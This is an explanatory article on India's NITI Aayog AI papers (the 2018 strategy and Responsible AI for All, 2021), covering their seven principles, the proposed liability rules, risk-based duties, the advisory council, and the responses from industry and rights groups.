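# NITI Aayog's Responsible AI for All papers and India's principles-based approach to AI

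## Who wrote the papers, and what did the 2018 strategy ask for?

*Responsible AI for All* is a two-part paper on artificial intelligence (AI) policy that NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published in February and August 2021. It followed a national AI strategy of June 2018 and gave India its first official principles for designing and using AI. Neither the paper nor the strategy is law. Part 1 sets out the principles, and Part 2 proposes ways to put them into practice. It combines self-regulation, in which firms set and follow their own rules with no legal penalty for breaking them, with mandatory duties for high-risk uses and for AI that public bodies buy.

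### An adviser that cannot regulate

The Union Cabinet created NITI Aayog (the National Institution for Transforming India) on 1 January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, which dated from 1950. The founding resolution, published in full on the prime minister's official website, PMIndia, lists thirteen objectives, including designing long-term policy, monitoring government programmes and giving departments a place to settle their differences. None of them allows NITI Aayog to issue rules, inspect a company or impose a fine.

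Its recommendations are therefore not binding until a body with legal powers adopts them. That could be Parliament or a ministry, such as the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy. It could also be a sectoral regulator, such as the Securities and Exchange Board of India, which oversees securities markets. In health and education, the states also have to agree. Anna Roy, the NITI Aayog official who led work on the 2018 strategy, told the news site FactorDaily that without the states "we cannot implement anything".

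NITI Aayog's papers carry more weight than an ordinary think tank's because the prime minister chairs the body and state chief ministers sit on its Governing Council. Companies and ministries therefore have reason to read the papers as hints of what the government may do next.

### Five papers and the people behind them

The series began with NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (the 2018 strategy). NITI Aayog then released two drafts for public comment, both titled *Working Document*. The July 2020 draft covered principles, and the November 2020 draft covered enforcement. NITI Aayog published the final principles in Part 1 of *Approach Document for India* (2021). Part 2, by Satish and Syal (2021), covers their implementation.

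| Date | Paper | Subject | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 2018 strategy | How India should develop and adopt AI | Discussion paper |
| July 2020 | July 2020 draft | Risks of AI and draft principles | Draft for comment |
| November 2020 | November 2020 draft | Enforcement of the principles | Draft for comment |
| February 2021 | Part 1 | Seven principles for responsible AI | Approach document |
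| August 2021 | Part 2 | Putting the principles into practice, with a proposed Council for Ethics and Technology | Approach document |

The two drafts have the weakest standing of the five. Each opens with a notice that its content "does not necessarily reflect the views of NITI Aayog".

NITI Aayog's own staff wrote the strategy and both final parts, with considerable outside help. In the 2018 acknowledgements Roy thanked NASSCOM, the main trade association of India's technology industry, the consultancies Accenture and McKinsey, and the hardware and computing companies IBM, Intel and Nvidia. She thanked Accenture again for a "special contribution" to producing the report. Accenture supplied diagrams for the introductory chapter on AI, one appendix reproduces a McKinsey guide to the technology, and another, on foreign AI strategies, credits McKinsey as its source. IBM was also NITI Aayog's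 partner in a project, described by FactorDaily, to build a model to predict crop yields in ten districts. The others Roy thanked were the founder of a start-up and researchers, including the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit in Mumbai. She did not list any rights or consumer organisation.

The list of contributors had changed by 2021. The World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution was "knowledge partner" for both parts. Google, Microsoft, the engineers' association IEEE and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a Delhi think tank, contributed to both, as did MeitY, the Reserve Bank of India and the National Health Authority. Neither list includes NASSCOM. For Part 1, Roy acknowledged legal inputs "enabled by Microsoft", without naming the lawyers. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, a large Indian law firm, provided the legal input for Part 2.

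The World Economic Forum (2020) called the process behind the principles a "large-scale stakeholder consultation". SFLC.in, a digital rights group, used India's right-to-information law to find out who had taken part. According to its *RTI Reply by NITI Aayog on Working Document on Responsible AI*, NITI Aayog named two expert consultations, on 13 December 2019 and 21 July 2020, both facilitated by the Forum's centre. SFLC.in counted only two civil society organisations as present, Vidhi and the Observer Research Foundation, another Delhi think tank. The experts at the July 2020 meeting saw the first draft nine days before its public release. Anyone could comment on the drafts once they were public, and the deadline for the second was 15 January 2021. The acknowledgements do not date anyone's contribution, and they do not prove that a company suggested any particular clause.

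### A plan to promote AI

The 2018 strategy began with a sentence in the 2018–19 budget speech. Finance Minister Arun Jaitley said that NITI Aayog would start a national programme on AI, "including research and development of its applications", as quoted in Business Standard's *Budget 2018* (2018). The resulting paper is mostly about developing the technology, as Jaitley asked. Ethics, privacy and security take up five pages, 85 to 89, out of more than ninety before the appendices.

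NITI Aayog gave the strategy the slogan "AI for All". The idea was that India should judge AI by how far it helped people who lack doctors, good schools or farming advice, and only secondarily by commercial growth. India would also serve as a "garage" for other developing countries, which could adopt systems that had already worked there. The strategy picks out five priority sectors:

- healthcare
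- agriculture
- education
- smart cities and infrastructure
- smart mobility and transportation

The case for state involvement rests on externalities, which here are benefits that a private seller cannot charge for because they reach people other than the buyer. NITI Aayog argued that companies acting alone might find investing in AI for farming neither profitable nor efficient. Roy told FactorDaily that companies had deployed AI where there was commercial interest, and that "we cannot depend on private motive" in sectors that provide public goods.

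In its 2018 strategy, NITI Aayog described the government's role in AI adoption as facilitator, "active promoter" and, where necessary, owner, but warned it not to crowd out private firms. It proposed public funding for research centres, a shared computing platform, tax breaks for retraining workers and a National AI Marketplace for trading data and models. To get this trade started, the government would set rules for the sale of personal data and standards for making data anonymous. Private operators would then build the exchanges.

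Despite its title, the paper is not a finished national strategy. Amitabh Kant, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, wrote in the introduction that it was meant to "lay the ground work" for one and had "consciously avoided" specifics such as execution and cost. The only budget forecast in the chapter on government action is a "significant budgetary allocation". Roy told FactorDaily that figures would need wider consultation, the same reason Kant gave, though the site reported estimates of up to $250 million in initial investment, at $10 million to $50 million a project.

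### Ethics and privacy: how much law?

NITI Aayog opened the chapter on ethics by observing that human officials, judges and regulators are biased too, and that an algorithm weighing more information might well discriminate less. It still wanted "much higher standards" of privacy and protection for AI tools than for the people they replace.

On bias, NITI Aayog argued that running on data does not make algorithms neutral, since data can perpetuate old prejudice. It proposed a modest remedy until researchers find a better one: identify the bias in each use, assess its effect and reduce it. On opacity, it preferred explaining how a system reaches its decisions to publishing the computer code, which few customers could read. It also worried that people who learned too much about a system's criteria would game them. It proposed no legal duty in either passage. The closest it came to proposing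 an institution was a consortium of ethics councils at the new research centres, which would define standard practices and monitor whether the centres followed them.

NITI Aayog was firmer on privacy, for which it listed seven measures. The first was a data protection framework "with legal backing". It endorsed the work of the Srikrishna Committee, which was then preparing a data protection law and whose principles included deterrent penalties and structured enforcement. Parliament passed such a law in 2023. The second measure was to create regulatory frameworks for individual sectors, using Germany's rules on self-driving cars and Japan's on robots as models. The third was to keep Indian law up to date with foreign law, including the European Union's data protection regulation and the French right to an explanation of administrative decisions made by algorithm.

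The strategy lists self-regulation fifth and gives it one sentence, recommending that developers and firms adopting AI use assessment tools to manage privacy risks. The other measures are adherence to international standards, research into privacy-preserving techniques and a public awareness campaign in several languages.

The legal element is weaker elsewhere in the paper. The table of government actions on page 93 replaces the sectoral frameworks with "guidelines" that the state would draw up with industry, and it requires data protection to work "without stifling innovation". Roy told FactorDaily that she did not want privacy "over hyped" to the point where data could not serve the greater good. NITI Aayog's summary of the strategy in Part 1 reduces the whole ethics chapter to "the development of guidelines for 'responsible AI'".

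### Who pays when AI causes harm

The last part of the chapter deals with liability, or who must compensate someone harmed by an AI system. NITI Aayog thought the debate had focused too much on blame. It pointed to air travel, which became safe because investigators found the cause of every accident and the industry changed its practice. The chapter names no body that would investigate AI failures in this way. It offers "one possible framework" for liability, in four parts.

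The first is a negligence test instead of strict liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, courts judge reasonable care by the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of preventing it. Firms would assess possible damage at every stage of development. NITI Aayog called this self-regulation, but the label fits loosely, because a court would probably hold a skipped assessment against the firm.

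The second part is a safe harbour, a rule that removes or limits a firm's liability if it has taken appropriate steps to design, test, monitor and improve its product. If those steps are written down, the firm knows beforehand what it has to do, whereas under a negligence rule a court decides afterwards what care was reasonable.

The third part is proportionate liability, under which each firm pays only for its own share of the fault. It replaces joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full sum from any one of the firms at fault. The fourth part is a requirement of actual harm, which rules out lawsuits over speculative damage or fear of future damage.

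A hypothetical case with invented figures shows the financial difference. A farmer follows an AI app's pesticide advice and loses a crop worth ₹500,000. One company developed the model and another sells the app.

| Facts | Rule more favourable to the victim | Rule that NITI Aayog proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies took reasonable care | Strict liability: the companies pay ₹500,000 | Negligence: the companies pay nothing and the farmer bears the loss |
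| The developer alone was careless, but had completed every step in the safe harbour | Negligence without a safe harbour: the developer pays ₹500,000 | Full safe harbour: the developer pays nothing. With a cap of ₹100,000, the farmer still bears ₹400,000 |
| Both were careless, the developer 80% at fault and the seller 20%, and the developer is bankrupt | Joint and several liability: the seller pays ₹500,000 | Proportionate liability: the seller pays ₹100,000 and the farmer bears ₹400,000 |
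| A neighbour took the same advice. Her crop is healthy but has a one-in-ten chance of failing, at a loss of ₹500,000 | Claims for risk allowed: ₹50,000 | Actual harm required: nothing unless the crop fails |

The third row depends on the bankruptcy. If both companies could pay, the farmer would recover ₹500,000 under either rule, ₹400,000 of it from the developer. Proportionate liability hurts the victim when a firm is insolvent or beyond the reach of an Indian court, and the start-ups that NITI Aayog hoped to encourage often fail.

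In every row, the proposed rule leaves more of the loss with the person harmed. One reasonable argument for this is that a company that must pay for errors it could not have foreseen may keep its product out of villages and clinics, where the strategy most aimed to expand the use of AI. Another is that a developer cannot control every buyer, which NITI Aayog had in mind when it singled out uses of AI that were "unexpected, prohibited, or inconsistent with permitted use cases". But the chapter lists the four rules without making this case or discussing what victims would lose under them.

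Victims would have difficulty proving who was at fault, for reasons NITI Aayog later gave in Part 1. Many parties shape an AI system's decisions, and an opaque system makes it hard to trace an error to any one of them. One of the paper's examples is Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, the safety driver was looking at a phone, and Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test vehicles. NITI Aayog found it difficult to say who was liable. Under a negligence test, the victim's family would have to establish that, and proportionate liability would add a dispute over each party's share.

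The four-part framework remained a suggestion. In the July 2020 draft, NITI Aayog noted that consumer protection law already covered accountability in general but that India still needed a framework to assign it for AI systems. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, the law firm that advised on Part 2, made much the same point in February 2026. Its *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026) warns that the country's liability laws were not designed for systems that are opaque, keep learning and involve many companies. The paper also proposes a safe harbour, an idea NITI Aayog first suggested in 2018.

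## What are the seven principles, and how much was left voluntary?

In Part 1, NITI Aayog set out one list of principles for everyone who builds, buys, regulates or uses AI, so that ministries, companies and standards bodies would share an idea of acceptable behaviour. NITI Aayog's July 2020 draft, *Towards Responsible #AIforAll*, had only named the seven principles. Part 1 kept the names and added definitions. The last column of the table matches each principle by subject to the constitutional provisions that Part 1 cites.

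| Principle | Requirement | Constitutional basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Systems work as intended and operators monitor them throughout their life. People who suffer unexpected harm can get redress, care and compensation | Article 21 (right to life) |
| Equality | Systems treat people equally when their relevant circumstances are the same | Article 14 (equality before the law) and Article 38 (reducing economic inequality) |
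| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Systems do not refuse a qualified person because of identity, deepen divisions such as caste and religion, or unfairly exclude people from services. Redress is affordable | Articles 15 and 16 (no discrimination) |
| Privacy and security | Training data stays private and secure, and only authorised people have access | Article 21 (right to privacy) |
| Transparency | Developers record how a system is designed and works, and open it to outside audit "to the extent possible" | Supreme Court rulings, with no article named |
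| Accountability | Everyone involved answers for their actions, assesses risks and impact, arranges audits and provides redress | The state's duty to account for its actions, with no article named |
| Protection and reinforcement of positive human values | AI promotes positive values and does not disturb social harmony | None given |

The definitions are more demanding than the names suggest, particularly on compensation and impact assessment. Part 2 repeats the principles in a shorter form without compensation, redress, impact assessments or the auditing process, so anyone who reads only Part 2 will think the principles are weaker than they are.

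Part 1 covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific problems that would ordinarily need an expert. NITI Aayog excluded artificial general intelligence, which could match people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. General-purpose chatbots, which became popular after the papers came out, fit the definition of narrow AI poorly because their developers do not build them for one task.

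### What the Constitution adds

NITI Aayog based the principles on "constitutional morality", the idea that judges should follow the values of the Constitution, such as equality and liberty, even where most people's moral views differ. Part 1 cites two cases on gay rights, *Naz Foundation* and *Navtej Johar*, and attributes both to the Supreme Court. But the Delhi High Court decided *Naz Foundation* in 2009. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2013, then itself decriminalised gay sex in *Navtej Johar* in 2018.

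Under constitutional morality, a company cannot defend a biased AI system by saying that it reflects society. Part 1's examples include a recruitment tool that Amazon tried out in 2015. The tool rated male applicants higher because it had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

The seventh principle is harder to reconcile with this idea. Suppose a lending system starts approving applicants from a caste that local lenders have always refused, and their neighbours resent it. Constitutional morality favours the loans, but a principle that AI should "not disturb in any way social harmony" could count against them. NITI Aayog did not explain which should prevail.

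The constitutional basis also constrains private companies less than government departments, because fundamental rights mainly bind the state. According to the law firm AMLEGALS, until 2023 people could claim rights under Articles 19 and 21 only against the state or a private body with public responsibilities. So when Part 1 appeared, someone whose privacy a private app had violated generally had to rely on ordinary legislation.

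The Supreme Court changed this by a four-to-one majority in January 2023, in *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh*. It ruled that people can enforce Article 19, which covers free speech, and Article 21 against private individuals and companies (JURIST, *India Supreme Court rules fundamental rights enforceable against private parties*, 2023). Lawyers call such rights "horizontal" (CLPR, *The Rehashing of Horizontal rights discourse*, 2023) because they apply between private parties as well as between citizen and state.

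The ruling helps most with privacy, which falls under Article 21, and much less with equality. Article 14 is addressed to the state, and Article 16 concerns public employment. Part of Article 15 does reach private businesses, but it deals with access to places such as shops and restaurants. A person whom a private bank's algorithm treats unfairly would still need a statute to rely on. Article 38 is a directive to the government that courts cannot enforce, so it gives no one a claim, although Part 1 lists it under fundamental rights.

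NITI Aayog noted that no Indian anti-discrimination law dealt directly with decisions by AI, but argued that existing laws covered such decisions because those laws did not specify how a decision had to be made. It thought this held particularly for bodies that already had a legal duty to be unbiased, a general duty that many private firms do not have.

### A fraud detector that cannot stop treatment

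Part 1's most useful example comes from PM-JAY, India's public health insurance scheme. Patients receive free treatment and the scheme pays the hospital. The National Health Authority, which runs the scheme, uses AI to find fraudulent claims among the many it receives each day.

When the system flags a case, it passes its reasons to the state's anti-fraud unit, which investigates. The patient still receives treatment without delay, but the hospital gets no money until the unit has resolved its queries. The authority chose this arrangement because wrongly refusing someone medical care does serious social harm.

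It also used the contract to discourage false alarms. When scoring bids, it reserved 8% of the marks for a system's ability to learn from feedback, "reduce false positives and handle errors". Part of the winning company's pay depends on the proportion of flagged cases that turn out to be real fraud. That alone would reward a company for flagging very few cases, so the contract also sets a minimum for the number and value of frauds found.

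Invented figures show why the minimum matters. Suppose that 1,000 claims are fraudulent:

| | Claims flagged | Real frauds among them | Share of flags that are right | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2,000 | 800 | 40% | 200 |
| System B | 100 | 95 | 95% | 905 |

If the authority measures the proportion against flagged claims, System B earns the higher bonus while missing nine frauds in ten. A minimum of, say, 500 frauds would rule it out.

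The design protects patients well, but it moves the cost of a mistake to the hospital. A small hospital that often waits for its money might become reluctant to admit the scheme's patients. NITI Aayog did not discuss this risk and gave no figures for wrong flags or late payments.

No AI law required any of these safeguards. The authority wrote them into its procedures and its contract, whose terms bind the supplier. Part 2 later recommended using public purchasing in much the same way.

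### Why principles came before law

NITI Aayog gave two main reasons in Part 1 for starting with principles. One was that regulation has historically lagged behind technology, and a detailed law on a field whose risks are still unclear could soon become outdated. The other was that governments generally keep binding rules for matters that are "well understood". It observed that most binding rules relevant to AI worldwide concerned data protection and were not specific to AI. It also thought a single set of rules would not suit uses as different as medical devices and film recommendations.

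These are good reasons to avoid a detailed general AI law, but weaker reasons to wait in areas where the harm is familiar. Part 1 says that not all the concerns about AI are new, and people understood unfair hiring and wrongful exclusion from benefits long before anyone automated them. Waiting would also add to the delay if regulation is always late.

NITI Aayog argued that existing law already covered many of the issues. For example, the Securities and Exchange Board of India issued circulars in 2019 requiring brokers, mutual funds and others to report their AI systems. The Code of Civil Procedure of 1908 requires judges to give reasons, so a court that automated a judgment would probably need a system whose decisions could be explained. NITI Aayog accepted that such laws would need adapting, and wrote that new legal protections "may be needed" for some algorithmic decisions and that some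 sectors might need their own AI laws.

### The self-assessment guide

For organisations that wanted to apply the principles at once, Part 1 included a self-assessment guide. It takes them through eight stages, from defining the problem to monitoring the finished system, with questions and suggested measures at each. Some of the measures are quite specific:

- Before development, set up an ethical committee to assess possible harm, and a complaints process that is ideally free.
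- During data collection, record which data are personal and who can see them.
- When people label the data, test how far they disagree with one another.
- Before release, calculate error rates for different groups of people and ask the ethical committee to review the results.
- After release, let outside parties examine how the system behaves.

Several items are instructions to put requirements in "the procurement document", which suggests that NITI Aayog had government buyers in mind as well as developers. But the guide has no pass mark, and nobody has to complete it or submit the answers. NITI Aayog described it as "only intended to serve as a guide".

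### Duties that rise with risk

In Part 2, NITI Aayog recommended risk-based regulation, with stricter duties where the likely harm is greater. A provision worded with "should" is a recommendation, rather than just an option as it would be with "may".

| Use of AI | Proposal in Part 2 | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Self-regulation and awareness campaigns, with little regulatory burden | Self-regulation "may offer the best approach" |
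| Unclear risk | Sandboxes, which are supervised trials, and other controlled deployments | Rules "may be developed" through them |
| High risk | Closer scrutiny and mandatory responsible AI practices | Varies between "should consider", "may mandate" and "mandatory adherence" |
| Bought by public bodies | Mandatory responsible AI practices | A direct recommendation to "mandate" |
| Any field with its own regulator | Existing rules continue to apply | Existing regulation "may continue" to oversee AI "for the time being" |

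NITI Aayog said that firms regulating themselves might need supporting structures for accountability, transparency and complaints, even for low-risk uses. It gave no examples of low-risk uses.

The paper is least clear about the high-risk tier, which covers AI that could violate fundamental rights or is "highly likely" to cause harm. In the chapter on government, NITI Aayog wrote that the state "should consider increased scrutiny and mandate responsible AI practices", which could mean that the state should impose duties or only consider them. The chapter on the private sector says that the government "may mandate" them, but the conclusion describes the paper as "recommending mandatory adherence to the principles" for high-risk AI.

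NITI Aayog was clearer about public procurement. Private firms had helped develop most of the AI that the government used, so purchasing rules could create demand for responsible practices without a new law. NITI Aayog wrote that procurement documents "must" deal with liability if someone uses AI in violation of the principles, but it warned against extra layers of regulation and administrative delay. Part 2 calls for specific indicators and ways of measuring them but does not supply any. An official writing a tender in August 2021 would have had the seven principles and the self-assessment guide, with no pass-or-fail test for bidders.

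Sectoral regulators would keep their role at every level of risk, because NITI Aayog wanted to avoid conflicting instructions and extra paperwork for firms that already had a regulator. It accepted that Parliament might have to act as high-risk uses matured. It gave the example of predictive policing, in which algorithms forecast crime. The law of evidence did not treat the output of such systems as electronic evidence and might need amending.

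### The German pyramid

Part 2 draws its central idea from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government. The commission delivered its opinion on 23 October 2019, according to the German data protection authority's page *Opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (BfDI, 2019). The opinion arranges AI and other algorithmic systems in a pyramid of five levels, with harmless systems at the base.

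| Level | Potential for harm | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban |
| 4 | Serious | The measures below, plus options such as continuous monitoring by a regulator through a live connection |
| 3 | Regular or significant | The measures below, plus options such as approval before release |
| 2 | Some | Measures such as published risk assessments, disclosure to regulators and audits |
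| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |

NITI Aayog reproduced the pyramid in an appendix and adopted, almost word for word, its rule that requirements should get stricter as the potential for harm increases. It also adopted the commission's view that an assessment must consider the software along with the people and setting around it.

Part 2 does not adopt the top of the German Data Ethics Commission's pyramid. It proposes no ban on any use of AI in India and no general system of approval before release. It also leaves open how to sort systems into levels. The commission wanted legislators to write one set of criteria combining the likelihood and severity of harm, while NITI Aayog suggested that a new advisory council could identify high-risk uses together with the sectoral regulators. Most importantly, the commission intended its pyramid for a binding European Union regulation,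 whereas NITI Aayog did not propose a general AI law.

### A council without powers

The new body was the Council for Ethics and Technology. NITI Aayog wrote that an independent advisory body "should be set up" at the highest level, with a remit covering all digital technology. Its proposed tasks were to:

- keep the principles up to date
- help regulators and ministries write consistent rules
- help draft legislation where necessary
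- identify high-risk uses
- prepare model tender documents for public buyers
- train officials and publish research
- advise the states, some of which already had AI policies of their own.

The Council would include experts in computer science, law, individual sectors, the humanities and social sciences, the environment, national security and cybersecurity, along with members from civil society, industry and standards bodies. Part 2 does not say how many seats each group would get, who would appoint the members or who would pay for the work. These omissions matter because the Council was supposed to be independent. The two foreign models NITI Aayog cited, in Britain and Singapore, both sat under a government department or agency.

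The Council could not have investigated a company, ordered it to change a system or fined it. NITI Aayog left enforcement to existing regulators and did not want to create "another layer of unnecessary supervision". This avoids duplication where a strong regulator exists, as in securities markets, but offers little protection where there is no such regulator. If a private employer's hiring software had discriminated, for example, the Council could have published guidance but would have depended on a ministry to act on it.

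### What changed between the draft and Part 2

NITI Aayog proposed the Council in its November 2020 draft, *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*. The draft mostly calls it an "oversight body" but gives it only an advisory role. Part 2 changed this proposal less than others. It uses the more accurate term "advisory body" and adds the environmental, security and cybersecurity experts.

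| Subject | November 2020 draft | Part 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Encouraged for private firms "in general" | Recommended for low-risk uses | Narrowed |
| High-risk uses | Government may impose duties | "May mandate" in one chapter, "mandatory adherence" in the conclusion | Kept, with inconsistent wording |
| Public procurement | Standards may become mandatory | Government should make responsible practices mandatory | Strengthened |
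| Proof of compliance in high-risk uses | Self-declaration or independent audit, depending on risk | External audits are one tool that firms could use | Softened |
| Ethics committees for public projects | Detailed model rules and membership | A group of experts may advise on some projects | Softened |
| Whistleblower protection | A task of the ethics committees | Not mentioned | Dropped |

In the draft's best-known phrase, NITI Aayog wrote that voluntary self-regulation "may be a good starting point for India". It reasoned that India had little private investment in AI and did not yet fully understand the local risks, while public awareness and market pressure had led firms elsewhere to regulate themselves. It expected the approach to change as the risks became clearer. Even the draft was not purely voluntary, since the next page proposes mandatory duties for high-risk uses.

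The ethics committees were the draft's most developed proposal. A public body buying AI could set up a committee to weigh the possible harm, recommend whether to approve the system and decide whether it needed an external audit. The members would include a data scientist, a lawyer, a social scientist or ethicist and a representative of the people who would use the system or be subject to it. The committee "should" also make sure the organisation protected whistleblowers who reported unethical practices. But the draft said only that a public body "may" create a committee, so these duties applied only if it chose to do so.

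In Part 2, NITI Aayog reduced this to an "institutional mechanism" of relevant experts, which public bodies "may" form depending on the project. The list of suggested members no longer includes anyone from the affected community. Part 2 lists internal ethics boards and external audits, alongside self-assessment, as tools private companies "could" use. NITI Aayog did not explain the changes.

Part 2 also provides that, until standards exist, the private sector "may be encouraged" to use the principles as "a starting point" and to consult outside experts and the people its systems affect. That sentence makes no exception for high-risk AI, so a company with a high-risk system could treat the principles as voluntary until the government acted, unless an existing law or contract applied.

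## How did industry and rights advocates respond?

Industry and rights groups both wanted NITI Aayog to treat dangerous uses of AI more strictly than harmless ones. They disagreed about whether private firms should face binding rules.

Industry responded mainly through NASSCOM and BSA, an international software group whose members include Amazon Web Services, IBM and Microsoft. The Data Security Council of India, a data protection body that NASSCOM set up, responded later. The rights advocates were SFLC.in; the Internet Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights; and two research groups, the Centre for Internet and Society and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. Each response addressed a particular document, so an objection to one draft may not apply to the next.

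| Document | Main responses |
|---|---|
| 2018 strategy | Centre for Internet and Society (2018) |
| July 2020 draft | Centre for Internet and Society and SFLC.in (August 2020), Centre for Communication Governance (September 2020), NASSCOM |
| November 2020 draft | NASSCOM (December 2020), BSA (January 2021), SFLC.in, Internet Freedom Foundation |
| Facial recognition paper of November 2022 | Internet Freedom Foundation, Data Security Council of India |

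### Self-regulation or co-regulation

The argument began with the 2018 strategy. Writing for the Centre for Internet and Society, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018) warned in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* against relying too much on self-regulation. They wrote that India had no robust industry bodies to govern their members, and they doubted that anyone could enforce rules that firms set for themselves.

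They pointed instead to co-regulation, in which industry writes codes that a public authority approves, supervises or enforces. Their model came from a report that a group of privacy experts wrote for the Planning Commission, NITI Aayog's predecessor. Under that model, industry would develop binding standards in line with a national privacy law, and a privacy commissioner would approve and enforce them.

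Suppose lenders agree to a code that requires them to test their loan software for caste bias. Under self-regulation, a lender that skips the test breaks only its agreement with other lenders. Under co-regulation, the commissioner could send the code back if the test was too weak, and could act against a lender that skipped an adequate test.

The proposal had a practical weakness because India had neither the privacy law nor the commissioner in 2018. The charge of over-reliance was also a little harsh on the strategy's privacy section, which put a data protection law first. The charge fits the passages on sectoral rules and liability better.

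Abraham and colleagues made several narrower requests. They suggested amending existing sectoral rules, which often takes less time than writing new ones, and NITI Aayog accepted in Part 2 that such rules might need additions for AI. They also asked for whistleblower protection, which appeared in the November 2020 draft but was later dropped. Part 2 does not include two other requirements they wanted: a kill switch on AI systems that control moving machinery, and a human in the loop wherever AI poses significant risks to safety or human rights.

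The dispute intensified when NITI Aayog called voluntary self-regulation "a good starting point" in the November 2020 draft. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Going beyond hashtags* lists "robust regulation for the private sector" among the four issues the foundation raised with NITI Aayog. BSA (2021) took nearly the opposite position on the same draft. It wanted any framework to be "guiding and collaborative" because prescriptive guidelines could do more harm than good in such a fast-developing field.

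In Part 2, NITI Aayog gave each side something by keeping self-regulation for low-risk uses and allowing for duties on high-risk ones. It did not include co-regulation, in which a public authority approves an industry code and then enforces it. That approach might have suited the many uses that are riskier than a film recommendation but less risky than a medical diagnosis.

### NASSCOM's five levels

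In the November 2020 draft, NITI Aayog invited comments on how to identify high-risk uses and how to ensure that firms complied. NASSCOM arranged a meeting between NITI Aayog and industry leaders on 9 December. According to NASSCOM (2020), it suggested on 15 December that India consider a risk-based model like the five-level one from Germany's Data Ethics Commission.

The suggestion was substantial because the German pyramid includes bans and the commission meant it for binding law. But NASSCOM did not say in its public summary whether India should copy the bans or the approvals before release. A trade body can sincerely support five levels and still argue that nearly all its members' products belong on the lowest two.

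NASSCOM also said that India needed to develop a market for qualified auditors, and it wanted the proposed Council to make this a priority. The draft allowed for independent audits of high-risk systems, but if few people were qualified to do them, firms would have to wait for an auditor or hire an unqualified one. The shortage could also be used to justify postponing compulsory audits, though NASSCOM's summary does not make that argument.

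Eight months later, NITI Aayog reproduced the German pyramid in Part 2. The timing is consistent with NASSCOM's influence, but no published document shows it. The German opinion had been public since October 2019, and NITI Aayog had already called for a "flexible risk-based approach" in the draft that NASSCOM was answering. BSA also wanted a risk-based approach. The idea had support outside industry too. In 2018, Abraham and colleagues had complained that the strategy did not treat uses such as healthcare and self-driving vehicles as more critical than others.

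NITI Aayog did not act on the point about auditors. Part 2 contains no plan to train or accredit them.

### What BSA supported and opposed

BSA called the November 2020 draft "a step in the right direction" and then listed its reservations.

| BSA's position on the November 2020 draft | Outcome in Part 2 |
|---|---|
| Supported duties that vary with risk and context | Kept |
| Supported an advisory body with members from many fields | Kept |
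| Wanted close work with MeitY at every stage | Partly accepted: the Council would work with MeitY on policy and training |
| Wanted references to "enforcement" removed | Removed from the title but not from the text |
| Supported audit methods suited to each system | Audits became an optional tool |
| Opposed compulsory data sharing | No such duty proposed |
| Wanted procurement guidelines for high-risk uses only | Rejected |
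| Opposed a preference for Indian AI products in procurement | No such preference proposed |
| Opposed national standards | Rejected |

Some of these objections were to measures NITI Aayog had not proposed. The draft did not give preference to domestic products or require data sharing. BSA also wrote as if private organisations in general would have to prove compliance by audit or self-declaration, but NITI Aayog had suggested this only for high-risk uses.

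BSA, whose members sell software to governments, wanted the guidelines limited to "a narrow section of high-risk use cases," which would have left more of those sales unaffected. NITI Aayog instead toughened its procurement proposal in Part 2 and applied it regardless of risk, against the wishes of a group that included Microsoft, one of its own contributors.

On standards, BSA argued that differing national rules would raise costs and make it harder for Indian companies to sell abroad. NITI Aayog had already written in the draft that international standards might not always be relevant or complete for India. A bias test written elsewhere, for example, may well leave out caste. NITI Aayog moved further from BSA's position in Part 2, writing that India should choose its standards "based primarily" on its own social, economic, political and cultural conditions, and use international ones where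 the goals were the same.

The Centre for Internet and Society called for stricter purchasing terms in its comments on the July 2020 draft. Mohandas, Basu and Tandon (2020), in *Comments on the Working Document*, argued that the draft did not consider the accountability of private firms, especially in public-private partnerships. They wrote that the Constitution makes the state answerable for violations of fundamental rights in a public function even when a private partner carries it out. They wanted contracts to specify who was liable, how often audits would take place, and that the developer might have to publish its source code if someone challenged the algorithm in court. They thought this would also benefit firms, which would know their obligations before a project began.

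NITI Aayog met the first of these demands when it wrote in Part 2 that procurement documents must deal with liability. It set no timetable for audits and did not mention disclosure of source code in court cases.

### A council in a "regulatory vacuum"

Both industry and rights advocates had doubts about the proposed Council for Ethics and Technology. On 23 November 2020, five days after the draft came out, NASSCOM asked its members in *Niti Aayog proposes Enforcement Mechanism for Responsible AI* (2020) whether such a body was "necessary at this stage" and how effective it could be. NASSCOM was not rejecting the Council, and by mid-December it was suggesting work for the Council to do.

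That autumn, in response to a separate paper from the telecom department, NASSCOM also objected that too many agencies were working on AI regulation and asked for a way to coordinate them. The Council could have provided that coordination or become one more agency for companies to follow.

In *Our Comments on "Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll"*, SFLC.in objected that enforcement through the Council would take place in a "regulatory vacuum", because India had no general or specific law on enforcing AI rules. It also said it was unclear how the Council's role would overlap with those of other authorities, including the Reserve Bank of India, the Securities and Exchange Board of India and the then-proposed data protection authority.

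The phrase "regulatory vacuum" overstates the gap in banking and securities, where regulators could already enforce rules. An advisory body can also give advice without a statute. But the objection holds for fields without a regulator, such as private hiring, and NITI Aayog did not resolve it in Part 2.

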